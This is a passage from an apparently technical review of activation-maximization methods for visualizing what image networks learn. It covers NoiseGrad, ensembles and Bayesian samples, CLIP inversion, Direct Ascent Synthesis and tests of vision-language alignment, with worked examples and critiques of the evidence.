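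The noise level also needs testing, since the 5% rule comes from attribution maps. One could run the search with σ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, then ask people who don't know the settings to identify the classes in the resulting images. Input noise would need the same tuning, since the attribution results changed when both methods used their best noise levels.

The other settings matter too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that activation maximization often needs different settings for different architectures, so a step size that suits the averaged objective may not suit the raw one. Fel and colleagues say that older methods produced few interpretable images for networks beyond VGG. An improvement on a ResNet-18 would therefore be useful, but a weak baseline would also make it easier to achieve.

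"More vivid" might partly mean "higher in contrast". In the single-unit calculation, weight noise pushed the inputs away from zero. For networks with the usual ImageNet normalization, zero is the average colour of the training images, so this would increase contrast. The effect may cancel out in a deep network, but it is easy to check by giving both sets of images the same contrast before comparing them.

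### The best image for the average may not be the best for the network

NoiseGrad changes the function that the search maximizes, so its best image need not be the one that excites the trained network most. A small example with two pixels shows why. Suppose the score is

g(x, W) = 10 − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1)² + 0.1x₁,

where both trained weights, w₁ and w₂, are 1 and each pixel must lie between −3 and 3. The score is high when the weighted sum is close to 1, with a small bonus for a bright first pixel. The best image for the trained network is (3, −2). Its weighted sum is exactly 1, and the first pixel is as bright as possible, so it scores 10.3.

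Now add weight noise with σ = 0.2. The weighted sum keeps its mean but gains a variance of 0.04(x₁² + x₂²). The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so the averaged objective is

10 − (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² − 0.04(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.1x₁.

The new term penalizes large pixel values. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a best image of about (1.13, −0.12).

| Image | Score on the trained network | Average score on the noisy networks |
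|---|---|---|
| Best for the trained network, (3, −2) | 10.30 | 9.78 |
| Best for the average, (1.13, −0.12) | 10.11 | 10.06 |

The trained network responds more strongly to the first image, but that image depends on two large values that nearly cancel, so small changes to the weights disturb its score. The second image is less sensitive to these changes, which is a reasonable basis for preferring it, though someone who saw only that image wouldn't learn that large opposite values strongly activate the network.

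If both searches found their true maximum, the NoiseGrad image could never score higher on the trained network than the other image. Real searches often stop at a local maximum, so either image could score higher. On the rippled hill, for example, the smoothed search reached the higher point.

Measuring the difference would take little compute. The program would run each finished image through the trained network and through a set of noisy networks not used in the search. This would give the table's four measures for each class.

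Bykov and colleagues don't report how the logits of their images compare on the trained network, so we don't know whether weight noise helped the search find a stronger input. It did if the NoiseGrad image has the higher logit. If that image has a much lower logit, the search gave up some of the network's response in return for stability under weight noise, as happened with crops and pixel noise in the MACO experiment on FlexiViT.

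### Later uses

Later researchers have mostly used or discussed NoiseGrad for attribution maps. *Finding the right XAI method* applies it to attribution maps in climate science. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) and *AdaptGrad* (2024) discuss it alongside SmoothGrad as a way to smooth the gradients behind such maps.

*DORA* is a more telling case because two of NoiseGrad's inventors and the developer of the visualization library are among its authors. It compares neurons by the inputs that activate them most, including synthetic images from activation maximization. Its review of earlier work lists NoiseGrad among the methods for improving attribution maps but omits it from the discussion of activation maximization. That discussion credits the Fourier basis with reducing noise and also describes random transformations and frequency penalties.

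*SALVE* (2025) uses a similar method to visualize features extracted from a network's internal activations. It penalizes large pixel values and total variation, and randomly transforms the image before each step. There appears to be no published replication of the NoiseGrad activation maximization experiment, or any published criticism that tests it directly.

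## Many networks instead of one: averaged ensembles and Bayesian samples

NoiseGrad creates all its altered networks from one trained network. A search can also average over separately trained networks, each started from its own random weights. The objective is still E[g(x, W)], but W now comes from repeated training instead of multiplicative noise on one set of weights. This average can remove patterns that remain after averaging over weight noise in a single network, but it can also remove information that people wanted about that network.

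### What separately trained networks have in common

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different networks, because the starting weights are random and so is the order of the training images. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this randomness affects the gradient of a class logit. They trained 30 ResNet-18 classifiers on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten distinct classes. The networks reached nearly the same accuracy, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradients for the same photograph could look very different. For one picture of a golf ball, the area that a single network's gradient highlighted hardly overlapped with the area in the average gradient. (The researchers picked such examples by hand.)

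To measure the variation over all the validation photographs, they took the 30 gradients for a photograph and computed the mean and the standard deviation at every pixel value. If m is the list of means and s the list of standard deviations, the signal-to-noise ratio is

‖m‖ / ‖s‖,

where the bars again stand for the norm. Suppose there are only two pixels and two networks, with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). The means are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are (2, 0), so the ratio is 1.41 / 2, or 0.71. The networks have the same gradient at the second pixel, but their large difference at the first one pulls the ratio below 1.

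On Imagenette the ratio averaged about 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the part they shared. The squares of the two norms add up to the average squared length of a single network's gradient, so the shared part accounts for only about a quarter of that squared length. The ratio is still well above chance. Thirty networks with nothing in common would have a ratio of about 0.18, because the mean of 30 random maps isn't exactly zero.

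The low ratio doesn't depend on one architecture or training method. It was 0.59 for VGG19 and 0.44 for the much deeper ResNet101. A slower, more conventional training method raised it to 0.79 for ResNet-18. In another comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the images also matters. Among small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio rose with the number of channels and fell with the number of layers. Adding ReLUs or max pooling lowered it sharply.

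*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports a more extreme case from biology. The study used gradients to select features related to heat stress in corals. When only the random training seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random selections would, while a simple statistical test selected the same features every time. With so few samples, a network has little to learn from, so the result is better evidence about small datasets than about image classifiers.

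Input noise may reduce these differences, but the evidence is mixed. When Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's input noise on top of Integrated Gradients, the ratio for ResNet-18 fell from 0.70 to 0.68 on Imagenette but rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on another dataset. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that input noise made the attribution maps of networks with different training sets more alike. Input noise does not reduce a pattern that is the same at all the noisy copies of an image, but averaging over networks shrinks that pattern if it exists in only one of them.

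### Searching on twenty networks at once

When the networks' differences are independent, averaging n gradients keeps the shared part and divides the standard deviation of the differences by √n, so the ratio of the shared part to that deviation grows in proportion to √n. Woerl and colleagues calculate a 5.5-fold gain for 30 networks and a 7-fold gain for 50. The ratio for one network is 0.59, so averaging three makes the shared part as large as the remaining variation. Twenty networks give a ratio of about 2.6 and 30 give about 3.2. Each added network helps less than the one before, so a ratio of 10 would take almost 290.

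Woerl and colleagues then used 20 of their ResNet-18 networks for activation maximization. At each step, they computed the gradient of the class logit on every network and updated the image with the average gradient, which is gradient ascent on the average logit. They used the visualization library lucent with its default settings, which include the random transformations and the Fourier basis of the GoogLeNet study. The single-network images in the comparison therefore already came from a constrained search on a smoothed objective.

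They printed two images for each of the ten classes, one from a single network and one from the ensemble. They judged that the ensemble images were often cleaner and seemed to show more complete features of the class, but were not qualitatively different. They report no ratings or scores, so this is the same kind of evidence as for the NoiseGrad pictures.

We would expect cleaner images from the square-root law. In a search on one network, that network's quirks persist at every step, so extra steps don't cancel them and they can build up in the image. But the ratio of 0.59 comes from gradients at real photographs, and could be higher or lower at the artificial images in a search.

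The ensemble also used 20 gradients per step, so this comparison, like the NoiseGrad one, lacks a baseline with equal computation. An easy fix is to pick one of the 20 networks at random for each step, which climbs the same average logit with as little computation as an ordinary search. Training the networks would then take the most computation.

Averaging can't remove a pattern that comes from the architecture, such as the gaps some strided layers leave in the gradient, because all 20 networks share it. Woerl and colleagues say that one should ideally average over architectures too, but that nobody knows which set of architectures would be right.

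*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares attributions from tree-based, linear and neural models that make similar predictions. With training randomness eliminated, models of the same class ranked features identically, but models of different classes often did not. An ensemble of one architecture can therefore produce a very stable picture that conflicts with the one another architecture would give.

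### A question about the data or about one network

Woerl and colleagues were mainly interested in studies that use a classifier as a tool, rather than in explaining the classifier itself. For example, researchers might train a classifier to predict the course of a patient's disease from tissue images, then use its attribution maps to find which visible features of the tissue matter. For that purpose, anything in the maps that changes with the random seed is noise, since the tissue doesn't depend on the seed.

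Someone checking one particular classifier would see the same variation differently. After viewing many maps in succession, the researchers concluded that the variation came partly from networks relying on different features of the same class. If the classifier being checked relies on an unusual feature, its visualization should show that feature.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws this distinction for methods that score the importance of input features. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model turned them down, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find the causes of a condition wants an explanation that is true to the data instead.

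Suppose the network in use is one of the 20 in the ensemble, and its gradient contains a pattern that the other 19 lack. Averaging shrinks that pattern to 1/20 (5%) of its original size but shrinks the random differences between networks only to 1/√20 (22%), so the pattern ends up well below the remaining noise. The ensemble could leave out the network in use and produce almost the same image. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) goes further by estimating feature importance from the data and predictions, with no access to the model, and describes its explanations as necessarily true to the data.

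An ensemble clearly suits one use of activation maximization in neuroscience. Researchers record how cells in an animal's visual system respond to images, train a network to predict the responses, and search for the image that the network predicts will most excite a given cell. The network is only a stand-in for the cell they want to learn about. In *Probabilistic neural transfer function estimation with Bayesian system identification*, Wu, Valera and colleagues (2024) write that such searches typically use an ensemble to avoid "the idiosyncrasy of a single model".

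Features that many networks share may be misleading even when the question is about the data. If most photographs of horses in a training set carry the same photographer's watermark, every network can learn to use it. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from the PASCAL VOC photographs. For the class "horse", at least 95% of the attribution maps from the sampled networks gave high relevance to a watermark in the corner of the picture. Averaging would rightly keep the watermark, because it is a real property of the dataset, even though it has nothing to do with what horses look like.

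### Ten sampled networks and a pasted sheep

Instead of averaging, one can make a separate image for each network and compare the images. Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, using networks sampled from approximate Bayesian posteriors. Bykov and two of his coauthors, Nakajima and Höhne, also worked on NoiseGrad.

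Their main example uses a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. To draw a sample, the program randomly switches off about 5% of the units in nearly every layer. Each random choice gives a slightly different network, and under certain assumptions the resulting networks approximate samples from the posterior. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one training run because, like NoiseGrad, it varies a single trained network. Woerl's team trained each network from scratch.

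The researchers drew ten samples and, for each one, searched for the image with the highest "farm" logit. They used 512 steps, random transformations and a Fourier basis. All ten images contained sensible farm features, such as red barns, animals, tractors, crop fields and fences, but the mixture varied from sample to sample.

They then took a test photograph of a farm with no animals in it, which the samples disagreed about. Four samples classified it correctly, and the other six labelled it "barn" or "vegetable garden". The images from most of these six contained fur or shapes like sheep, horses and cows, while the images from the four correct samples did not. This suggested that the six samples relied on animals to recognize a farm.

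To test the idea, the researchers found another farm photograph, with a tiny sheep in it, that all six samples classified correctly. They cut out the sheep and pasted it into the first photograph. All ten samples then classified the edited photograph as a farm.

The experiment is stronger than a comparison of pictures because it used the visualizations to predict what would change the networks' answers. Two further examples had the same result. In one, the failing samples had animals in their images, and pasting in a horse corrected them. In the other, the failing samples had red barns in their images, and pasting in a barn corrected them.

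Still, three selected photographs can't show how often such predictions succeed. Grinwald and colleagues also don't report a control with a different pasted object. A sheep is good evidence for a farm, so it might have raised the farm logit in any of the ten samples, including the four whose visualizations showed no animals. Those four were already correct, so a higher farm logit wouldn't have changed their labels. Measuring the logits would help. If the visualizations describe real differences, the sheep should raise the farm logit more in the other six samples than in these four, and a tractor of the same size should not produce that difference.

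### How an average can merge or drop strategies

The farm example shows what an averaged search could hide. Suppose four of ten networks respond only to barns and the other six only to animals. An image has limited space, so if a share b of it shows barns, at most the remaining share, a = 1 − b, can show animals.

Suppose first that each network's logit is proportional to the space given to its feature, 10b for the barn networks and 10a for the animal networks. The average logit is

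0.4 × 10b + 0.6 × 10a = 4b + 6a.

Animals score higher than barns in every part of the image, so the best image contains only animals. The four barn networks don't affect the result, and a viewer couldn't tell from this image alone that they exist.

Now suppose that each additional barn or animal adds less to the logit than the one before, so that the logits are 10√b and 10√a. The average is then 4√b + 6√a, which is largest when barns take up 31% of the image and animals 69%.

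| Image | Average logit if proportional | Average logit with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Only barns | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Only animals | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 31% barns, 69% animals | 5.4 | 7.2 |

With square roots, the averaged search produces a convincing farm with both barns and animals, although none of the ten networks responds to both. This image would get a logit of 8.3 from the animal networks and 5.5 from the barn networks, while an image made for either group alone would get 10 from that group.

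The outcome also depends on the scale of the logits, because a network with larger logits has more influence on the average, whether or not it is a better classifier. In the proportional case, doubling the barn networks' logits would make the average 8b + 6a, and the best image would contain only barns, even though barn networks are in the minority.

There are two possible explanations for the "more complete" features in the ensemble images of Woerl and colleagues. Each of the 20 networks may respond to all the features of a class, but noise hides some of them in that network's own image. Or each network may respond to only some of the features, and averaging combines them into a picture that describes no single network. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, saying that single networks seem to model a class less completely than a set does. Twenty separate images per class would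 help to tell the two apart.

Averaging attribution maps has the same weakness. In their paper on Bayesian networks, Bykov and colleagues collected attribution maps from a network with dropout for one picture of trousers. The maps fell into seven clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of reaching the prediction. They warn that a mean map can lose this variety.

They suggest two alternatives, which treat each pixel separately. The intersection map shows the 5th percentile of a pixel's relevance over the sampled networks, so a pixel stands out only if at least 95% of the networks give it high relevance. The union map shows the 95th percentile, which is high if as few as 5% of the networks do. For a photograph with both a barn and a sheep, the ten networks in the farm example would give an empty intersection and a union with both objects. Comparing the two maps shows that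 the networks differ, which the mean map can't show. But neither map shows which features belong together in the same network, so finding that out requires the separate maps or their clusters.

### Clusters of images and their link to uncertainty

Comparing images by eye becomes difficult as their number grows from ten to a hundred. Pixel-by-pixel comparison doesn't work either, because it would count two images of the same barn in different places as very different. Grinwald and colleagues therefore trained another network to turn each visualization into a short list of numbers. They trained it to produce similar lists for two altered versions of the same visualization (cropped, flipped or recoloured) and dissimilar lists for different visualizations.

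They first checked that the measure wasn't just picking up the random starting point of the search. They ran five searches on each of 100 sampled networks and found that images from the same network lay much closer together than images from different networks. This result also supports the interpretation of the farm images, since a second search on the same sample would probably have shown similar content.

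The researchers then made "farm" images for 100 samples from each of several approximations to the posterior and grouped them into clusters. The result depended strongly on how they had drawn the samples:

| How the samples arise | Clusters | What the images contain |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation (KFAC) around one trained network | 2 | Nearly all farm features in both, with more tractors in one and more red barns in the other |
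| MultiSWAG, with samples around ten separate training runs | About 10 | Mostly one cluster per run. Three favour certain features and the rest mix them all |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5% to 25% | 5 to 7, or more at the highest rate | Many clusters specialize, for example in barns and fields, tractors and fields, or animals and fences |

The researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots and images, so it is partly a matter of judgement. Their numerical measure of diversity gave the same order, with the Laplace approximation lowest, MultiSWAG next and dropout highest.

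Surprisingly, switching off units in one network produced more varied images than ten separate training runs. Some of this variety may reflect damage to the network rather than different strategies. At 25% dropout, the images became less clear and fell partly into groups with different colour schemes, and accuracy dropped to 51.7%, compared with 55.7% at 5% dropout. Yellowish and greyish images of a farm count as diverse, but they don't suggest different ways of recognizing a farm. Averages over altered copies of a single network may have the same problem, since the copies may differ in ways that separately trained networks would not.

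Grinwald and colleagues also compared the diversity of the images with the uncertainty of the predictions. They measured uncertainty by predictive entropy. For an image, this averages the class probabilities over the sampled networks and computes

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the classes. If every network is certain that a photograph shows a farm, H is 0. If half are certain of "farm" and half of "barn", the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and H is 0.69. Over 100 sets of 100 sampled networks each, the diversity of the images and the mean entropy had a correlation of 0.83. In a linear fit, differences in image diversity would account for 69% of the variation in entropy between sets.

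The correlation makes it less likely that the differences between the images are arbitrary. But the researchers didn't draw the 100 sets at random. They started each set with a random sample, then repeatedly added the sample whose image was closest to that of the last one added, removing it from the pool. If later sets were built from the leftovers, they may have contained more unusual networks, some of them worse classifiers. Entropy also rises when each network's own prediction is uncertain, even if all the networks rely on the same features. The correlation therefore fits the idea that different strategies cause uncertain predictions, but doesn't establish it.

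For their models of the mouse visual cortex, Wu and colleagues drew 100 networks from an approximate posterior and made a separate image for each, to test whether a faint detail appeared consistently enough to be taken seriously. Models whose images varied more across the samples predicted the recorded responses less well, with a correlation of −0.95 over 60 trained models. Much of this correlation came from a few settings that constrained the weights too strongly, where predictions suddenly got worse and images more varied. Among individual cells, the relationship was clear for an ordinary ensemble but not for either of the Bayesian methods.

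### Larger networks and the neurons inside them

Averaging separate training runs loses less if the runs produce similar networks, and wider networks seem to be more similar across runs. Grinwald and colleagues trained networks from a fifth to ten times the standard width, ten times at each width, and made images for the class "castle". As the networks got wider, the images from separate runs became more alike, while the images from samples around the same run became more varied. This agrees with the higher signal-to-noise ratios that Woerl's team found in wider networks. Some theory also predicts that very wide networks converge on similar solutions.

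All these comparisons concern class logits. It is clear which logits to average because the "farm" output has the same meaning in every network. A hidden neuron usually has no counterpart in the other networks. The 57th channel of a layer might detect fur in one network and windows in another, and averaging the two would produce an image of nothing in particular.

Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis*, derived all their networks from the same trained parent, so they could compare neurons by position. They made some networks by removing half the parent's weights at random and training the rest a little further, and others by saving the parent at different points of continued training. They kept the visualizations separate and measured the differences between them. The networks with missing weights produced more varied images than the saved copies.

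For networks without a common parent, researchers have to match the neurons first. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same inputs through two models and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. The matched neurons also responded more selectively than the others. As models grow, an ensemble average could therefore give a clear picture of more neurons but a smaller fraction of the total.

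Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, match combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They train a shared set of concepts and a decoder for each network that reconstructs its activations from those concepts. They can then choose a concept and, using MACO's constraints, search for the image that activates it most in each of three vision models. The formula has one argmax per model rather than an average inside a single argmax, so it produces three images of the same concept that a viewer can compare.

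## Noise, random shifts and several image scales together in CLIP and vision-language models

The searches described so far targeted a neuron or a class. With a model that handles both images and text, the target can be a written phrase. Researchers have combined pixel noise, random shifts, several image scales and several networks in a single search with these models. This can produce recognizable pictures, but the effect of each technique is hard to isolate.

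### A text as the target

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder V turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder T turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its own caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score for an image x and a text p is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

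g(x) = V(x)·T(p) / (‖V(x)‖ ‖T(p)‖).

An ordinary class logit is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, with weights fixed by training. In CLIP, the text encoder supplies the weights, so typing a phrase creates a new output to maximize. Because the formula divides by both norms, the search can't raise the score just by making the image's embedding longer.

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, used such searches to look for biases. They made 100 images for "a successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified 98 of them as showing a man. For a big dog chasing a small kitten, one search produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which suggests that CLIP matches the words but not which adjective belongs to which animal. They caution that these faults need not appear in normal use of CLIP.

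Their search already averaged over random rotations, shifts, scalings and colour changes, with Gaussian noise added half the time. It also penalized total variation and began with a 64-pixel image that grew to 128 and then 224 pixels. They report no run without the noise.

Some averaging seems necessary to get meaningful images from ordinary CLIP models. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a direct search gives mainly noise on ordinary models but recognizable features of the text on adversarially trained ones. An ordinary CLIP model could also give meaningful images when the objective included several altered copies of the image, though adversarially trained models were still clearly better. Averaging also helped somewhat in classifiers, and robust training helped more.

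### Direct Ascent Synthesis

The multi-scale search came out of research on adversarial examples. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that people could often interpret adversarial changes built as a sum of patterns at different resolutions, whereas the usual kind looks like static. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used this method to generate images from CLIP without further training.

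The search adjusts a set of square colour grids P_r, each r cells wide, from a single cell up to 224 by 224. The image is

x = x₀ + Σ U(P_r),

where x₀ is the starting image, U enlarges a grid to full size, and the sum runs over the resolutions r. With K CLIP models and N random alterations a₁ to a_N, the search looks for the grids that maximize

(1/KN) Σ Σ cos(V_k(a_j(x)), T_k(p)).

At each of 100 steps, the program adds up the enlarged grids and makes 32 copies of the result. It shifts each copy by up to 56 pixels and adds pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It then computes the gradient of the average score over three CLIP models and updates all the grids together.

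The finest grid has one cell per pixel, so the search can still reach the same images as before. Like the Fourier basis, the grids change the path of the search but not the score of any image. For example, a row of four pixels might have a fine grid of four cells and a coarse grid of one cell that covers the whole row. If the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the fine grid raises every pixel by the step size η. The coarse cell adds up the four gradients, so it raises every pixel by another 4η. If the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum is zero, so only the fine grid changes the pixels. The alternating pattern therefore still grows, but at one fifth the speed of the uniform one.

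The same arithmetic applies to the spectrum of the images. Fort and Whitaker note that it matches that of natural photographs, in which a wave's power falls roughly as 1/f² with its frequency f. In a full-size image of width R, each cell of an r by r grid covers (R/r)² pixels, which speeds up the patterns that the grid can hold by about that factor. A wave with f cycles across the image needs a grid at least 2f cells wide. If there is a grid at every resolution and the search uses plain gradient ascent, adding up (R/r)² from r = 2f to R gives a total speed-up of about R²/(2f) for all but the finest waves. The wave's strength is then proportional to 1/f and its power to 1/f², even if the gradient is white noise.

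So a natural spectrum is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned, because the grids would produce a similar one anyway. But the grids contain no information about castles or pandas, so a recognizable castle must come from the model.

### What each ingredient contributes

Fort and Whitaker write that neither shifts nor noise is sufficient alone, but give no measurements for either. Their ablation consists of pictures and removes the random alterations and the extra models together, so a worse picture could be due to the missing noise, shifts, models or some combination.

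The number of models is the only ingredient whose effect has been measured separately. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) ran Direct Ascent Synthesis on 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO photograph collection. Using three CLIP models instead of one lowered the FID (lower is better) from 161.8 to 121.6. On a second collection, Flickr30k, it fell from 220.5 to 161.1. Fort and Whitaker had called the gain from more models marginal, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. But some of the gain may come from the extra computation, since three models supply three gradients for every copy.

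The evidence on scales is less direct. In the same MS-COCO comparison, the older search by Kazemi and colleagues reached an FID of 140.1 with one CLIP model, better than the multi-scale search's 161.8 with one model. The multi-scale search had a slightly better Inception score, another measure of image quality, at 5.7 against 4.8. The two searches differ in many other ways, including the older one's total variation penalty and gradual increase in image size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grids. Still, the results make it doubtful that the grids alone explain the quality of the images.

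D'Orazio and colleagues also tested a coarse-to-fine schedule in their method, which represents the image as a small neural network and adjusts its broad features first. Without the schedule, the FID on 1,000 captions worsened from 107.1 to 185.1 and stripes appeared early in the run. But two other variants, listed in their table as lacking both the schedule and a second component, scored 111.3 and 119.7, so the size of the schedule's own effect is unclear.

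Nobody measured the effect of noise alone in any of these searches. To do so, someone could run a search with the noise level set to zero and everything else unchanged, then run it with noise but no shifts. This would be quick, since D'Orazio and colleagues timed the three-model search at about 45 seconds per image. Until someone does it, the calculations for simpler cases are the best guide to what noise and shifts each remove.

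Repeated runs of Direct Ascent Synthesis don't add much information either. D'Orazio and colleagues found that, for a fixed text, the variance in pixel values between runs was 0.006 for Direct Ascent Synthesis and 0.045 for their own method. Ten similar castles from repeated runs are therefore poor evidence that CLIP links the word "castle" with only one kind of building.

### A target from inside a language model

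A vision-language model can answer questions about pictures. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch. A small connector converts these vectors into the format of a language model's word vectors, and the language model then processes the patches and words in one sequence.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, asked how early in the language model a picture of Jupiter and the word "Jupiter" have similar representations. "Layer one" is the language model's first layer, which the image reaches after passing through the whole vision encoder. Earlier studies had found such alignment mainly in the middle and late layers. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), which instead compared a range of vision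 models and language models, also reports that alignment is strongest in similar layers.

To get the target, the researchers give the model the word as if a user had typed it and record the activations at the word's position in the chosen layer. They then subtract the average activation for 100 other words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge", because the activations for all words share a large component. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though they differ only in their second coordinates, which are opposite. After subtracting (10, 0) from both, the cosine is −1.

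The image also needs a single vector. The program takes each patch's activation, subtracts the average activation for a plain grey image, and forms a weighted average in which patch i has a weight proportional to

exp((sᵢ + log gᵢ)/τ).

Here sᵢ is the patch's cosine with the target, gᵢ is larger for patches near the centre of the image, and τ sets how selective the average is. In layer 1, τ was 0.005. At that value, if two patches are equally far from the centre and one has a cosine 0.01 higher, it gets about 7.4 times the weight, so a few patches can dominate the score. The preference for the centre starts strong and weakens during the run. Wybitul and colleagues added it to get one object in the middle instead of scattered fragments, so the method is partly responsible for the pictures having a single, centred object.

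The rest is Direct Ascent Synthesis on one network. The image is 448 pixels wide and consists of 23 grids, from 8 by 8 to full size. Each of the 600 steps averages over eight copies of the image, each with its own random shift and noise.

| Ingredient | Fort and Whitaker | Wybitul and colleagues | Effect measured alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.1 | No |
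| Random shifts | Up to 56 pixels, a quarter of the width | Up to 56 pixels, an eighth of the width | No |
| Several scales | 1 to 224 cells wide | 8 to 448 cells wide | No |
| Several models | Three | One | Yes, by D'Orazio and colleagues |

The layer-one study shows that a search with noise, random shifts and several image scales can produce recognizable images without an ensemble. It includes no runs that remove any of these three.

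### How often GPT-5 recognized the images

Wybitul and colleagues tested 105 concepts, from "octopus" to "philosophy", at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not used in the search, to say in one word what was in each image, ten times without help and ten times with the category named ("What animal is in the image?"). A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, marked whether each answer named the concept.

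The table gives approximate results for layer 1. The last column shows what GPT-5 would score if it took an answer that is correct for one image and gave it for every image in the category.

| Category | Concepts | With the category named | Without help | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | Over 50% | 45% | 10% |
| Seasons | 4 | 70% | Almost none | 25% |
| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% | 10% |
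| Celebrations | 6 | 30% | Almost none | 17% |

The animals are the strongest case, since GPT-5 recognized nearly as many without help. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the rates, because most categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers. That holds for animals but much less well for seasons, where naming the category leaves only four possible answers, so the 70% rate for seasons is weaker evidence. Famous people, nationalities and tasks such as "translating" failed at almost every layer even with the category named.

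Many images contain the written word or other text describing the concept, and some of the successes don't depict the concept at all. Without help, this text often explained the successes for objects and cities. An image containing the word "Paris" is evidence that the model links written words in images to typed ones, but it doesn't show whether the model links the typed word to the look of the city. The researchers didn't count how many images contained text.

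### The model or the construction?

A multi-scale search favours broad shapes, and the weighting favours one object in the centre. Together, these preferences might produce an animal-like blob that GPT-5 then identifies as an animal. Wybitul and colleagues rely mainly on recognition by an independent model to rule this out. They argue that if GPT-5 identifies the octopus, the text vector must have contained visual information that the search recovered.

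The results across layers show that the grids, shifts and noise alone don't produce recognizable animals. The images for layers 15 and 20 of Gemma were made with the same grids, shifts and noise as those for the other layers, but recognition fell to nearly zero for almost every category. The step size and τ differed between some layers, but layer 10 had the same settings as layers 15 and 20, and GPT-5 still recognized about 40% of its animals.

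A test with real photographs suggests why the search failed in the middle layers. The researchers compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to the white noise than to either fruit. Since noise can score higher than a photograph of an apple in those layers, an unreadable image produced there may accurately reflect what the layer matches to the word. In a second model, InternVL 3 8B, the photographs matched their words in every layer, and the animal images stayed recognizable in the middle layers.

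The weighted average of patches favours the centre of the image. Replacing it with a plain average lowered recognition of animals in layer 1 from over 50% to 35% and made the images more diffuse. The weighting thus improves the pictures but isn't responsible for all of the successes. A further control could run the search on random target vectors and ask GPT-5 which animal it sees, which would show how often the construction and the question produce an animal's name by themselves.

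Using GPT-5 as the judge raises another problem, because it might recognize an octopus from patterns that mean nothing to a person. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the same multi-scale construction to make adversarial images that fool large vision-language models other than the ones used to make the images. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 did, and they had no human raters. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the images to find out what Gemma associates with a word. It matters less for their main claim, because if a vector taken from the word "octopus" in Gemma leads, through an image, to the answer "octopus" from GPT-5, the vector has carried information about octopuses into the pixels, whether or not people can see it.

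They also point out that a failed search doesn't rule out that a concept aligns, since the search itself may be inadequate, and that shifts, noise and grids may already be too restrictive for some concepts. Their success rates are therefore lower bounds on how many concepts align.

Krojer and colleagues provide support from real photographs rather than synthesized images. They compared each patch's vector inside the language model with the vectors of words in about three million captions. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, GPT-5 judged that the closest words fitted the image for 68% of patches, and its judgements agreed substantially with human annotators'. This worked even with a vision encoder trained without text.

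They also found that patches in the first layers most resembled words from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. Wybitul and colleagues always took the word and the image from the same layer. If Gemma follows the same pattern, their layer-1 searches had a poorly matched target, and a word vector from layer 8 or 10 might give clearer images.

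## Tests of whether a readable image tells the truth about the network

GPT-5 can name the octopus in a synthesized image if the image resembles one, but the image may still be a poor guide to how the network under study responds to photographs. Researchers have tested this by asking people to use visualizations to predict a network's responses, and by comparing the network's internal activity on visualizations and on photographs.

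### Methods that survive because people like their images

An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that activation maximization involves two searches. The program adjusts an image to raise a score, and researchers adjust the program, keeping a new penalty or step size if it makes the images easier to understand. After many rounds the images look meaningful, but because the researchers selected for this, it is weak evidence that the network's features are meaningful.

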